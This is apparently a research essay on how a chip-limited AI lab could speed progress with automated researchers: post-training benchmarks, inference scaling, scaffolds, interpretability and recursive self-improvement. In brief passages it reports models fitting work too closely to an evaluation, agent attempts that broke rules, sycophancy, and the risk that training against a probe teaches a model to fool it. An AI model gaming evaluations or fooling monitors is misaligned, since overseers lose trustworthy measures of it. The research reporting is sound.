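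With the same surrounding software, switching the AI model changed the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. This suggests that a lab with a fixed supply of chips could get much more out of each reinforcement learning experiment if it had better AI researchers. But supervised methods still did best on every task except ALFWorld under the fixed budgets, so agents with small budgets had little reason to use reinforcement learning even when they could make it work.

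### Newer results

Agents improved quickly on *PostTrainBench*. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 percent. Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1 percent, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2 percent within about half a year of Sonnet 4.5's release. In the 2026 ICML version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9 percent, achieving about 47 percent of the developers' improvement.

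Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained a model to be better at post-training. Their software searched recent conference papers and a public evaluation platform for datasets, and turned 281 of them into practice projects. Frontier models attempted the projects for up to five hours each. Gao and colleagues threw out attempts that broke the rules, followed poor methods or produced no measurable gain. They split the remaining 324 into 1,240 training examples and fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

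The table compares that model with others that Gao and colleagues ran themselves. The Lite version of the benchmark has 12 five-hour projects. A score of 0 means the agent's model was no better than the base model, and 100 means it matched or beat the developer's version.

| Agent's model | *PostTrainBench* | Lite version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B before training | 13.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B after training | 30.0 | 53.3 |
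| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 62.9 |

These scores are not strictly comparable with the official ones because Gao and colleagues used a weaker chip than the H100, downloaded useful datasets in advance and gave agents extra instructions for organizing their work. These differences probably had little overall effect, since GPT-5.5's official score is 27.2.

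If each practice attempt used one chip, the attempts that Gao and colleagues kept took at most 1,620 chip-hours, worth about $3,200. Discarded attempts, the frontier models' own inference and the final training add to that, but the project is still very small by a leading lab's standards. The Qwen model also learned by distillation from frontier models and ended up about as good as GPT-5.5, which doesn't show that a lab could use this approach to build a model better than its current best.

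OpenAI now uses the Lite benchmark to judge whether its models could help improve AI, most recently in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 models were clearly better than GPT-5.5 at choosing training data and finishing experiments on time, but that they often fell back on a few familiar strategies and couldn't reliably design and run a full post-training recipe for different models and goals. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes fitted their work too closely to the evaluation and got worse results.

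None of this tests post-training on a model near the frontier. The largest base model in *PostTrainBench* has four billion parameters. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* comes closer, since its automated system post-trained models of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters from start to finish. But no public human result exists at those sizes to compare with, and A-EVO Lab says the runs show only that the system works at this scale, not that its models are competitive. The paper's main result comes from one benchmark and one 30-billion-parameter model.

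### What a lab short of chips could expand

Supervised fine-tuning has the most room for extra researchers. If a trial on a trillion-parameter model costs about $300, a lab could run 1,000 a day for about $100 million a year, before the cost of testing the resulting models. That is around 2 percent of OpenAI's preparatory budget for 2024. Automated researchers could use the trials to find which examples a model still needs, fix one weak skill after another, and tune smaller models for particular jobs. Lambert thinks the open research literature has neglected key ideas in post-training for years. Leading labs may have explored some of them privately, but a shortage of researchers could plausibly explain why the others were neglected.

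The gains from this work are probably limited. Fine-tuning is very good at bringing out what a base model already knows, and leading labs have been doing it for years. A fix for one skill could also weaken another, and a released model needs all its skills, so the lab would have to test its improvements together. Those tests would take more compute than the separate trials.

Reinforcement learning offers larger gains. Forethought thinks it has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the past few years. Automated researchers could write and check its training problems, find mistakes in the programs that score answers, and cancel weak runs early. They could also use fine-tuning to prepare a model for problems it would otherwise never solve. This would get more from each run, but the model's attempts at the problems would still take chips. So the lab would do best to put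 much of its extra labor into fine-tuning and preparing reinforcement learning runs, and most of its post-training compute into the runs.

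## Inference-time methods

A lab can also use inference-time methods to get better results from a finished model without training it further. Finding these methods requires no training runs, but using many of them takes a lot of compute.

### How the methods work

The simplest method is to let a model write more reasoning before it answers, so it can break a problem into steps and find its own mistakes. Tools let a model run code or search for facts it never learned. Memory software saves notes from earlier work and gives the model the relevant ones later. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that combines these methods.

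A lab can also have the model try a problem many times and use a checker to pick an answer. The checker might be a set of software tests, a proof-checking program or another model. If each try succeeds with probability p and the checker always recognizes a correct answer:

chance of success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 89 percent of the time, but ten tries take ten times as much compute as one. If the lab checks each answer as it arrives and stops at the first correct one, or after ten tries, it needs about 4.5 tries on average.

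When the number of chips is fixed, extra tries at one problem leave less compute for others. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 10,000 tries a day and that checking them takes no compute.

| How the lab uses its chips | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each problem | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten tries at each problem | 1,000 | 893 |
| Up to ten tries, stopping at the first success | 2,241 | 2,000 |
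| One try, with a scaffold that doubles the success rate | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| One try, with a scaffold that doubles the success rate but triples the compute | 3,333 | 1,333 |

Repeated tries let the lab choose which problems it solves, but they don't increase the number it solves. They help if one problem matters far more than the rest, such as a bug that is holding up a training run, but not if the lab has 10,000 equally useful problems. A scaffold that raises the success rate without using more compute helps in both cases.

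Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes extra tries less useful. If the model solves half the problems 40 percent of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 20 percent, but ten tries solve just under half of all the problems. Checker mistakes also reduce the benefit. If the model has a 20 percent chance on every problem, the checker accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, and the lab takes the first answer accepted, ten tries give a correct answer 78 percent of the time instead of 89. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which extra sampling beats extra training only if the checker is good and the task is easy enough.

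### Trading training compute for inference compute

A model that works longer on a problem can sometimes match one that had more training. In an early estimate for Epoch AI in 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson gave a rule of thumb that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute could reduce one about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats this rule. For problems whose solutions take little compute to check, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a millionfold increase in inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

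Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, made a newer estimate from published benchmark results. To reach the same score on GPQA, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much, but these token counts differ only 14-fold. The increase in inference compute is probably smaller still, because models with less training tend to be smaller. By the Chinchilla recipe, a tenth of the training compute gives a model about a third the size, so 14 times the tokens would take about 4.5 times the compute. All these figures are rough, since the models also differ in age and design.

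Even at the lower figure, this is a poor trade for a model that a lab uses heavily. At the chip price used earlier, replacing a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with one of 10²⁴ saves about $20 million once. If every answer then takes 4.5 times as much compute, the extra inference cancels that saving by the time the larger model's inference would have cost about $6 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on inference in 2024. The trade could make sense for a few very hard questions, but not for the models that run thousands of automated researchers.

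Such a lab has more reason to spend extra training compute to save inference. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated that a lab that knows how many tries its model will make at each problem should train a much smaller model on much more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten tries with the same number of operations as one try by a 70-billion-parameter model. They confirmed the result by training such models, but all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were easy. They also counted a problem as solved if any try was correct, which assumes a perfect checker. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review, cautions against using this kind of evidence to infer one best balance between model size and inference.

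### Where more inference stops helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much extra inference compute improves models' performance. They gave six leading models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit from its typical level to the level the researchers used.

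| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
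| HealthBench (health advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Some gains also depended on feedback that real research rarely provides. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not.

More tokens help most with long tasks whose results an agent can check. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. That is 20 times the tokens for tasks about seven times as long. If a lab with a fixed number of chips gave all its agents the higher limit, it could run only a twentieth as many tasks, and the total human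 work they covered would fall by almost two thirds. The higher limit would still be the right choice for a project that can't be split into two-hour pieces.

Stronger models get more from extra inference on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, although the smaller model gained more on an easier benchmark. Returns to extra tokens flattened in every half-year period in the data, but the budget at which models peaked generally rose over time. A lab that stopped training better models would therefore probably also stop finding new uses for long reasoning.

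### What better scaffolds add

Changing a model's scaffold can greatly affect its performance even when its weights stay the same. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), one model scored 24 percent on Terminal-Bench with a basic scaffold and between 33 and 61 percent with five publicly available ones. *MemoHarness* (2026), which learns from records of earlier attempts, reached 80.6 percent on Terminal-Bench, 8.4 points more than OpenAI's Codex, though comparing it with a commercial product doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

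AI agents can now do much of this research. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), an agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds and wrote new ones. The agent's best scaffold for Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 percent on Terminal-Bench, compared with 74.7 percent for a strong scaffold built by hand.

The search itself can be cheap. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) used the same kind of search to improve a scaffold for GPT-5.6 Luna, raising the model's score on a newer version of Terminal-Bench from 52.8 to 62.9 percent. The search took 22 hours and cost $117. When they tested each scaffold on only a fifth of the tasks, mostly ones on which earlier scaffolds had disagreed, the cost fell to $30 and the final score was only about one point lower. But they chose and scored the scaffolds on the same 89 tasks, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

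Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether better scaffolds let a model solve new problems or just solve the same ones more often. On a test of predicting criminal charges, a better scaffold raised the single-try score of a 20-billion-parameter model by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model with a basic scaffold. With 64 tries at each problem, the small model with the better scaffold was only 3 points ahead of the same model with the basic one, and 4 points behind the larger model. About 21 of the 25 points came from problems the small model could already solve some of the time.

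This gain is still useful to a lab short of chips, because a model that succeeds more often needs fewer tries. In the earlier example, a scaffold that raised the success rate from 20 to 40 percent would halve the compute per solved problem, if each try used no more tokens than before. The scaffold would do little for problems the model can't solve at all.

There were exceptions when the model could look things up. Asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, the model with the basic scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 tries. With the better scaffold, it searched for a name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. But on hard questions overall, even a search for scaffolds that focused on those questions only raised the share the small model solved in 128 tries from 71 percent with the basic scaffold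 to 73 percent. A model four times its size solved 78 percent.

### What it costs to test an agent

An agent's score varies between runs, and each run can take hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected the costs of several large tests, mostly at the prices outside customers pay.

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| One agent on GAIA (general assistant tasks) | up to $2,829 |
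| One agent on MLE-bench (75 machine learning contests) | about $5,500 |
| One agent on PaperBench (reproducing 20 research papers) | about $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | about $40,000 |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, eight runs each | about $320,000 |

A test can therefore cost far more than the change it measures. The PaperBench figure is about 30 times the cost of one fine-tuning trial on a trillion-parameter model. Agent benchmarks are also hard to shrink. Researchers can cut ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but Hugging Face puts the reduction for agent benchmarks at only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

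A leading lab could still afford this research. OpenAI's preparatory budget for 2024 would have paid for more than 400,000 PaperBench evaluations. Using the results would take more compute than the research itself if the lab adopts a method that uses more tokens and every automated researcher runs it all day. Cunningham and colleagues list slow growth in inference compute as a possible bottleneck for this reason. If research needs both capable models and a lot of inference, better models help less when there aren't enough chips to run them.

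The lab might do better to look for methods that use fewer tokens. Hugging Face describes a test in which the choice of setup changed the cost of the same tasks by a factor of 33. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent scored 40 percent for $1,577, while another scored 42 percent for $171. If automated researchers found such savings in the lab's own software, the lab could run more researchers on the same chips. Finding them is the most promising use of inference-time research for a lab in this position, though the savings would run out once the obvious waste was gone.

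### How long the gains last

A stronger model probably makes many scaffold gains unnecessary, since a larger model with a basic scaffold matched or beat a small model with an improved scaffold on Kim and colleagues' hardest problems. The improved scaffolds also didn't carry over well to new tasks. One that Kim and colleagues tested on three new datasets scored 6 to 11 points below the basic scaffold over 64 tries. A rule in it that had suited legal cases with several charges made the model give two answers to banking questions that allow only one.

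Even so, a new model can need a new scaffold to perform at its best. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that, on a benchmark of reproducing published research, Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than with the benchmark operators' earlier scaffold. The operators then declared the benchmark solved. Each generation of models therefore gives scaffold researchers new improvements to look for. A lab that trained new models less often would keep its existing gains from scaffolds for longer but find fewer new ones.

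The lab could make some gains permanent by using a compute-heavy method to solve problems, keeping the correct answers, and training the model to find them in one try. Suppose a model with a 20 percent success rate per try solved about 8,900 of 10,000 problems when given ten tries at each. If training on those solutions raised its success rate to 40 percent, it would from then on need half as many tries per solved problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, treats this use of inference inside a lab separately from serving customers because the two have different consequences for governance.

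Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this loop exist, since the cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, but found no direct evidence that labs are running the loop. Part of that fall comes from better hardware, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get all of it. As in reinforcement learning, the model can't learn from problems on which every try fails, so to keep going the loop would need methods that solve problems the model couldn't solve before. Kim and colleagues' scaffolds seldom did that on hard questions.

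## Interpretability as a guide to model design

Most of the research described so far relies on trial and error. Interpretability researchers instead look inside a trained model for a fault or mechanism that suggests how to improve its architecture, data or training.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for using interpretability to guide model design. It calls current practice guess-and-check. In its example, a model trained on math solutions written in pirate-speak gets better at math but also learns to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can separate these two lessons inside a single training update, so a developer could in principle keep the math and discard the pirate-speak. Deleting the pirate-speak part of the update fails, because the model finds another way to learn it. Goodfire says other methods work, though so far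 mostly on fairly simple behaviors.

The approach could suit a lab with many automated researchers and few chips, because much of the work is analyzing models the lab has already trained.

### What the tools cost

As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect one thing, such as whether the model is making a false claim. A sparse autoencoder breaks each list down into a few components, called features, from a very large set. Many features match something recognizable, such as Chinese text or toxic language.

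Figures for the compute used to train autoencoders are scarce, but the autoencoders' size allows a rough estimate. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides autoencoders for every layer of seven models. For an eight-billion-parameter model, each autoencoder has 4,096 inputs and about 65,000 features, which requires about 540 million parameters. The model has 36 layers, so a full set has about 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model.

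By the same arithmetic as for ordinary training, this set of autoencoders would need about 150 chip-hours, or $300, per billion tokens of training text. A set scaled in proportion for a trillion-parameter model would need about 18,000 chip-hours, or $37,000, per billion tokens. Even with ten billion tokens, it would cost less than 2 percent as much as a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In February 2026, Goodfire described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, so the work is feasible at that size. But each autoencoder fits one layer of one model, so the lab would need a new set for each new model.

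Researchers also need to know what the features mean, so an AI model usually reads the passages that activate each feature and writes a short description. The set for the eight-billion-parameter model has about 2.4 million features. If a trillion-parameter model used 2,000 tokens on each, the descriptions would take about 10,500 chip-hours, 70 times as much as training the autoencoders on a billion tokens. A lab would probably use a smaller model for most of them, but the example shows that interpretability can need a lot of inference compute even when it needs very few experiments.

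### Attention sinks

The best-known case concerns attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. A transformer has many attention heads, and each divides its attention among the tokens in shares that must add up to 1. When no token is useful to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink.

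Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, nearly removed the sink by adding a gate, a small component that can reduce a head's output to almost nothing when the head has nothing useful to add. The table compares two models, each with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token.

| Measure | Standard attention | With the gate |
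|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity (error in predicting text, lower is better) | 6.03 | 5.76 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 52.9 | 55.3 |

The gate helped much more in models extended to handle texts longer than any they had trained on. At 128,000 tokens, a model with the gate scored 58.8 on a test of long texts, against 31.7 without it. Developers have since used gates in large models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

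But interpretability mostly explained this gain afterwards. Gates are an old idea, and Qiu and colleagues found the best one by training more than 30 variants. Only then did they study it and see that the sink had almost disappeared. The 15 runs in their main comparison would have taken about 6,800 chip-hours each at the chip speed used earlier, or about 100,000 in total, nearly as many as the Chinchilla study.

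Another fix seems to have come after the diagnosis. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each attention head a dummy entry that can absorb unused attention and adds nothing to the output, a design that makes sense only as a response to the attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng et al., 2026) reports that adding such an entry raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points in models of 0.6 billion to 2 billion parameters.

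Fu and colleagues then made a discovery of their own. The first token contributes almost nothing to a head's output, so the attention a head puts there works like a volume control:

strength of a head = 1 − share of its attention on the sink

An attention head that puts 80 percent of its attention on the attention sink works at about a fifth of full strength. Researchers measured this in existing models and found that the same few heads accounted for most of the activity whatever the text. They added a term to the training objective that rewards a model for using its heads more evenly.

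This is the clearest case of interpretability leading to a better model. Average accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.4 points. Gains this small could partly be noise, but a gain in every comparison is unlikely to be luck. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on reasoning tests also rose, from 56.5 to 59.0, when it was fine-tuned with the new term. Training the 18 small models would have taken only about 4,300 chip-hours, or $8,600.

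It is unclear how far such findings carry over to other models. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) added the gate to models with about one million parameters and did not see its published effect. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to three components, each of which is missing from at least one other model that still has a sink. A fix based on how one architecture works may therefore fail in another.

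### Tests drawn from the study of copying

Interpretability can also supply a good small test. Researchers found "induction heads" in transformers, which find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This helps a model pick up patterns from its input text.

State-space models, an alternative to the transformer, keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, so they need less compute on long texts. Early versions were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) tested two-layer models on two artificial tasks. The first was to repeat what had followed a special marker earlier in the text. The second was to recall one item's partner after seeing several pairs.

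| Design | Copying after a marker | Recalling a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The two existing state-space designs failed at copying, so the researchers built a new one, H3, that could do it. H3 also did better on a benchmark of real language. The researchers used existing knowledge of how transformers work to design it.

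A test like this is useful to a lab with few chips because training a two-layer model takes very little compute, so automated researchers could screen thousands of designs. But the test can only rule designs out, since a design that copies perfectly may still be worse than a transformer when both are scaled up.

### Features as a guide to post-training

Much of the recent work uses features to decide what a model should learn in post-training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied a public preference-tuning dataset. They checked which features were more active in the better answer of each pair and predicted that training would strengthen them. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the data, the predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in how much each group of features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt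 were less accurate, at 58 percent.

A lab could make such predictions before training. In this case, the analysis showed that some examples would teach the model to comply with harmful requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. Bhalla and colleagues then changed the training reward to discount the unwanted features. This raised refusals of harmful requests in models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and kept much of the accuracy gain from preference tuning.

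They had less success with four narrower faults, such as flattering users who propose dubious physics theories. Their best method reduced all four on average, but only the drop in made-up web links was statistically significant. Finding the data behind a behavior also does not guarantee a fix. For one fault, they removed the examples that seemed responsible, but the model still picked up some of the behavior. An earlier training stage had contained many more examples of the same kind.

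In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims, using probes as the reward in reinforcement learning. A program can't check most factual claims, so the usual method would be to have a stronger model look up each one. Instead, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label a set of examples, trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels, and rewarded Gemma when the probes predicted that it had properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim.

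Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for every reward would have cost about $344,000. The full system cut false claims by 58 percent, but only 10 points came from the trained model. The rest came from probes that monitored the model as it wrote and prompted it to fix mistakes, with 32 attempts at each fix. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

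This result matters more for a lab short of chips than the size of the gain suggests, because probes might extend reinforcement learning, with little compute, to tasks whose answers software can't check. The probes also captured information that Gemma couldn't put into words. When Prasad and colleagues picked the best of 256 attempted fixes, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's written ratings. However, the probes learned from labels supplied by Gemini, a stronger model, and a leading lab would have no stronger model to supply them. Training against a probe can also teach a model to fool it, a risk that Prasad and colleagues reduced by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model.

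*Qwen-Scope* is a sign that a major developer also sees a use for features in training. Its team found a feature that was active when a model slipped into Chinese while answering in English, and penalized such features during fine-tuning. It also strengthened features linked to repetition to generate examples of endless repetition, which are otherwise rare, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to avoid them.

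All of this post-training work began with interpretability, but nearly all of it corrected faults in behavior. There is little sign that it made models better at reasoning or coding.

### Has interpretability improved AI much?

Some people in the field doubt that interpretability has contributed much to capabilities. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the objection that AI has progressed astonishingly fast without interpretability playing a prominent part. Potts, an interpretability researcher, thinks this is unfair. His counterexamples include H3 and a 2013 image classifier that its designers improved by studying what its layers responded to. He also argues that every major innovation came from extensive analysis of how networks behave.

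That last argument is weaker than it seems, because Potts counts informal analysis, guided by intuition and rough experiments, as interpretability. Most skeptics would accept that researchers look at their models before changing them. They doubt that detailed study of a model's internal mechanisms works better than simply trying things, and the gated attention work, in which trying things came first, supports their view. Potts himself asks the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models.

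A related objection comes from AI researcher Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human insight. The objection is weaker for a lab with a fixed stock of chips, because the argument depends largely on compute getting cheaper.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Automated researchers might cope better, since they can read millions of feature descriptions. But they would have to tell which ones matter, and models did badly at picking out the key findings in Epoch AI's tests of real work.

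Labs can also design models from the start to be easier to understand. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), such models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, so a lab taking this route would currently have to accept somewhat less capable models.

The best reply to the skeptics is that few people have tried to use interpretability to guide model design. *Qwen-Scope* notes that researchers have mostly used autoencoders to describe finished models and have rarely connected them to model development. Most of the attempts described here date from 2025 and 2026. If a shortage of researchers has held the work back, having many automated researchers would help a lot.

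The evidence that interpretability can guide model design is very thin. When diagnosing a model's internals led to a measured improvement in general ability, the gain was usually a point or two, in models of eight billion parameters or fewer. The people who proposed each method also ran the tests, and researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked. None of this work shows that interpretability finds more improvements than trial and error on the same chips. A lab could test this on small models by giving two groups of agents equal chip time, including inference, and letting only one group use interpretability tools. Until somebody does that, a lab short of chips has good reason to put some of its spare research labor into interpretability, but little reason to cut its experiments in the hope that interpretability will replace them.

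## Whether gains from these directions can keep capabilities growing

Better data, fine-tuning and scaffolds can all improve a lab's models without more chips, but these improvements don't guarantee further growth. A 12-fold gain from better data would equal about a year of recent progress, and the lab would then need another gain of that size to keep up that pace. Growth speeds up only if each improvement helps the lab find the next one sooner.

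Chan and colleagues give an example in which AI has fully automated AI research. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. At that rate, a lab would make a thousandfold gain in about a year and a half. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same gain would take almost four years. If each doubling took 10 percent longer than the last, it would take about six years. So a lab could still make very large gains without self-sustaining acceleration, as long as its software quality kept doubling.

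### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three responses that companies could measure:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each response is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates if a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads, through all three responses, to a further gain of more than 1 percent.

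Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency. They base this on past growth, since efficiency roughly tripled each year and so did the staff and experiment compute of leading labs. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. If better algorithms raise a model's score as much as extra training compute does, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

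They found almost no data on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be for the next doubling of efficiency to come as fast as the last. Research productivity would have to rise about 15 percent for each point gained in capability score. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles a lab's research effort, which is just enough to meet the condition. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

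Staff productivity probably rose by less than 15 percent per point on the index. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no gain, that is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

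Even 9 percent is probably high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and because labor is only one input to research. According to one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labor has that weight and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labor raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

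The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain a year would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small-scale pretraining, about 1.5-fold a year, would raise it to more than 40 percent. The lower rate better fits a lab whose training runs have stopped growing, although it leaves out post-training. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from a period of rapid growth in compute probably overstate the returns on a fixed stock of chips.

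Research effort probably responds more strongly to AI capability than it did in 2025. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 percent of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. METR also estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's study. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that the company was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing an acceleration.

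### How compute-light research could change the result

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to calculate how much research effort rises with each point on the index, without relying on researchers' own estimates. They treat AI labor as inference compute multiplied by a measure of the model's quality. Older estimates of how inference compute can replace training compute imply that each point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. They multiply that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers to get the effect on total research effort.

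A lab would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold at the top of this range, and all of it at the bottom. In the earlier model with two research directions, a lab that did only compute-heavy research used 20 percent of its chips to run researchers, and one that did only compute-light research used 80 percent. At the top of the range, research effort would rise about 6 percent per point in the first lab, which is too little for acceleration, and about 24 percent in the second, which is enough.

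This is a good argument that compute-light research could change how fast capabilities grow as well as raise their level. But it holds only if progress in those directions depends mostly on thinking. A lab that simply ran more agents and fewer experiments would do more thinking without getting more from it. The compute-light gains would also have to keep improving the whole model, which they may not do for long.

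### Growth spurts

The condition can hold for a while and then fail, because the responses change as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. One example is the earlier case of two necessary processes whose compute costs add, if the two start out equally efficient and AI researchers improve only the second.

| Improvement in the second process | Gain in overall efficiency | Effect of a further 1% improvement in the second process |
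|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 times | 0.50% |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency can at most double. After a 100-fold improvement in the second process, a further improvement to it has only a fiftieth of the effect it would have had at the start. The lab can still find better algorithms for that process, but they barely improve its models, and so barely improve its AI researchers.

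A lab that improved only the parts of its work that need little compute could stall in the same way. In reinforcement learning, training on a model's attempts takes about three times as much compute as generating them. If automated researchers made generation 100 times as efficient without improving training, a run would become only 1.33 times as efficient. The lab could then make further progress only by improving the training step.

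Better data is less vulnerable to this problem. If a model learns more from cleaner text at every step, the gain applies to the whole training run. The two-process example applies most to work such as speeding up kernels or model-serving software, which saves compute in one part of the process.

Progress can also stall because a method nears a natural limit, as kernels may soon do. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining data gives a one-time boost, but that labs may be able to keep producing more post-training data, partly by automating the work.

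Software as a whole may be far from its limits. Forethought guesses that after AI first fully automates research, software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient. It started from the gap between the 10²⁸ FLOP it assumes training such an AI would take and the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. It then estimated how much more efficient than the brain software could become with better data and learning methods. Forethought acknowledges that much of this is guesswork.

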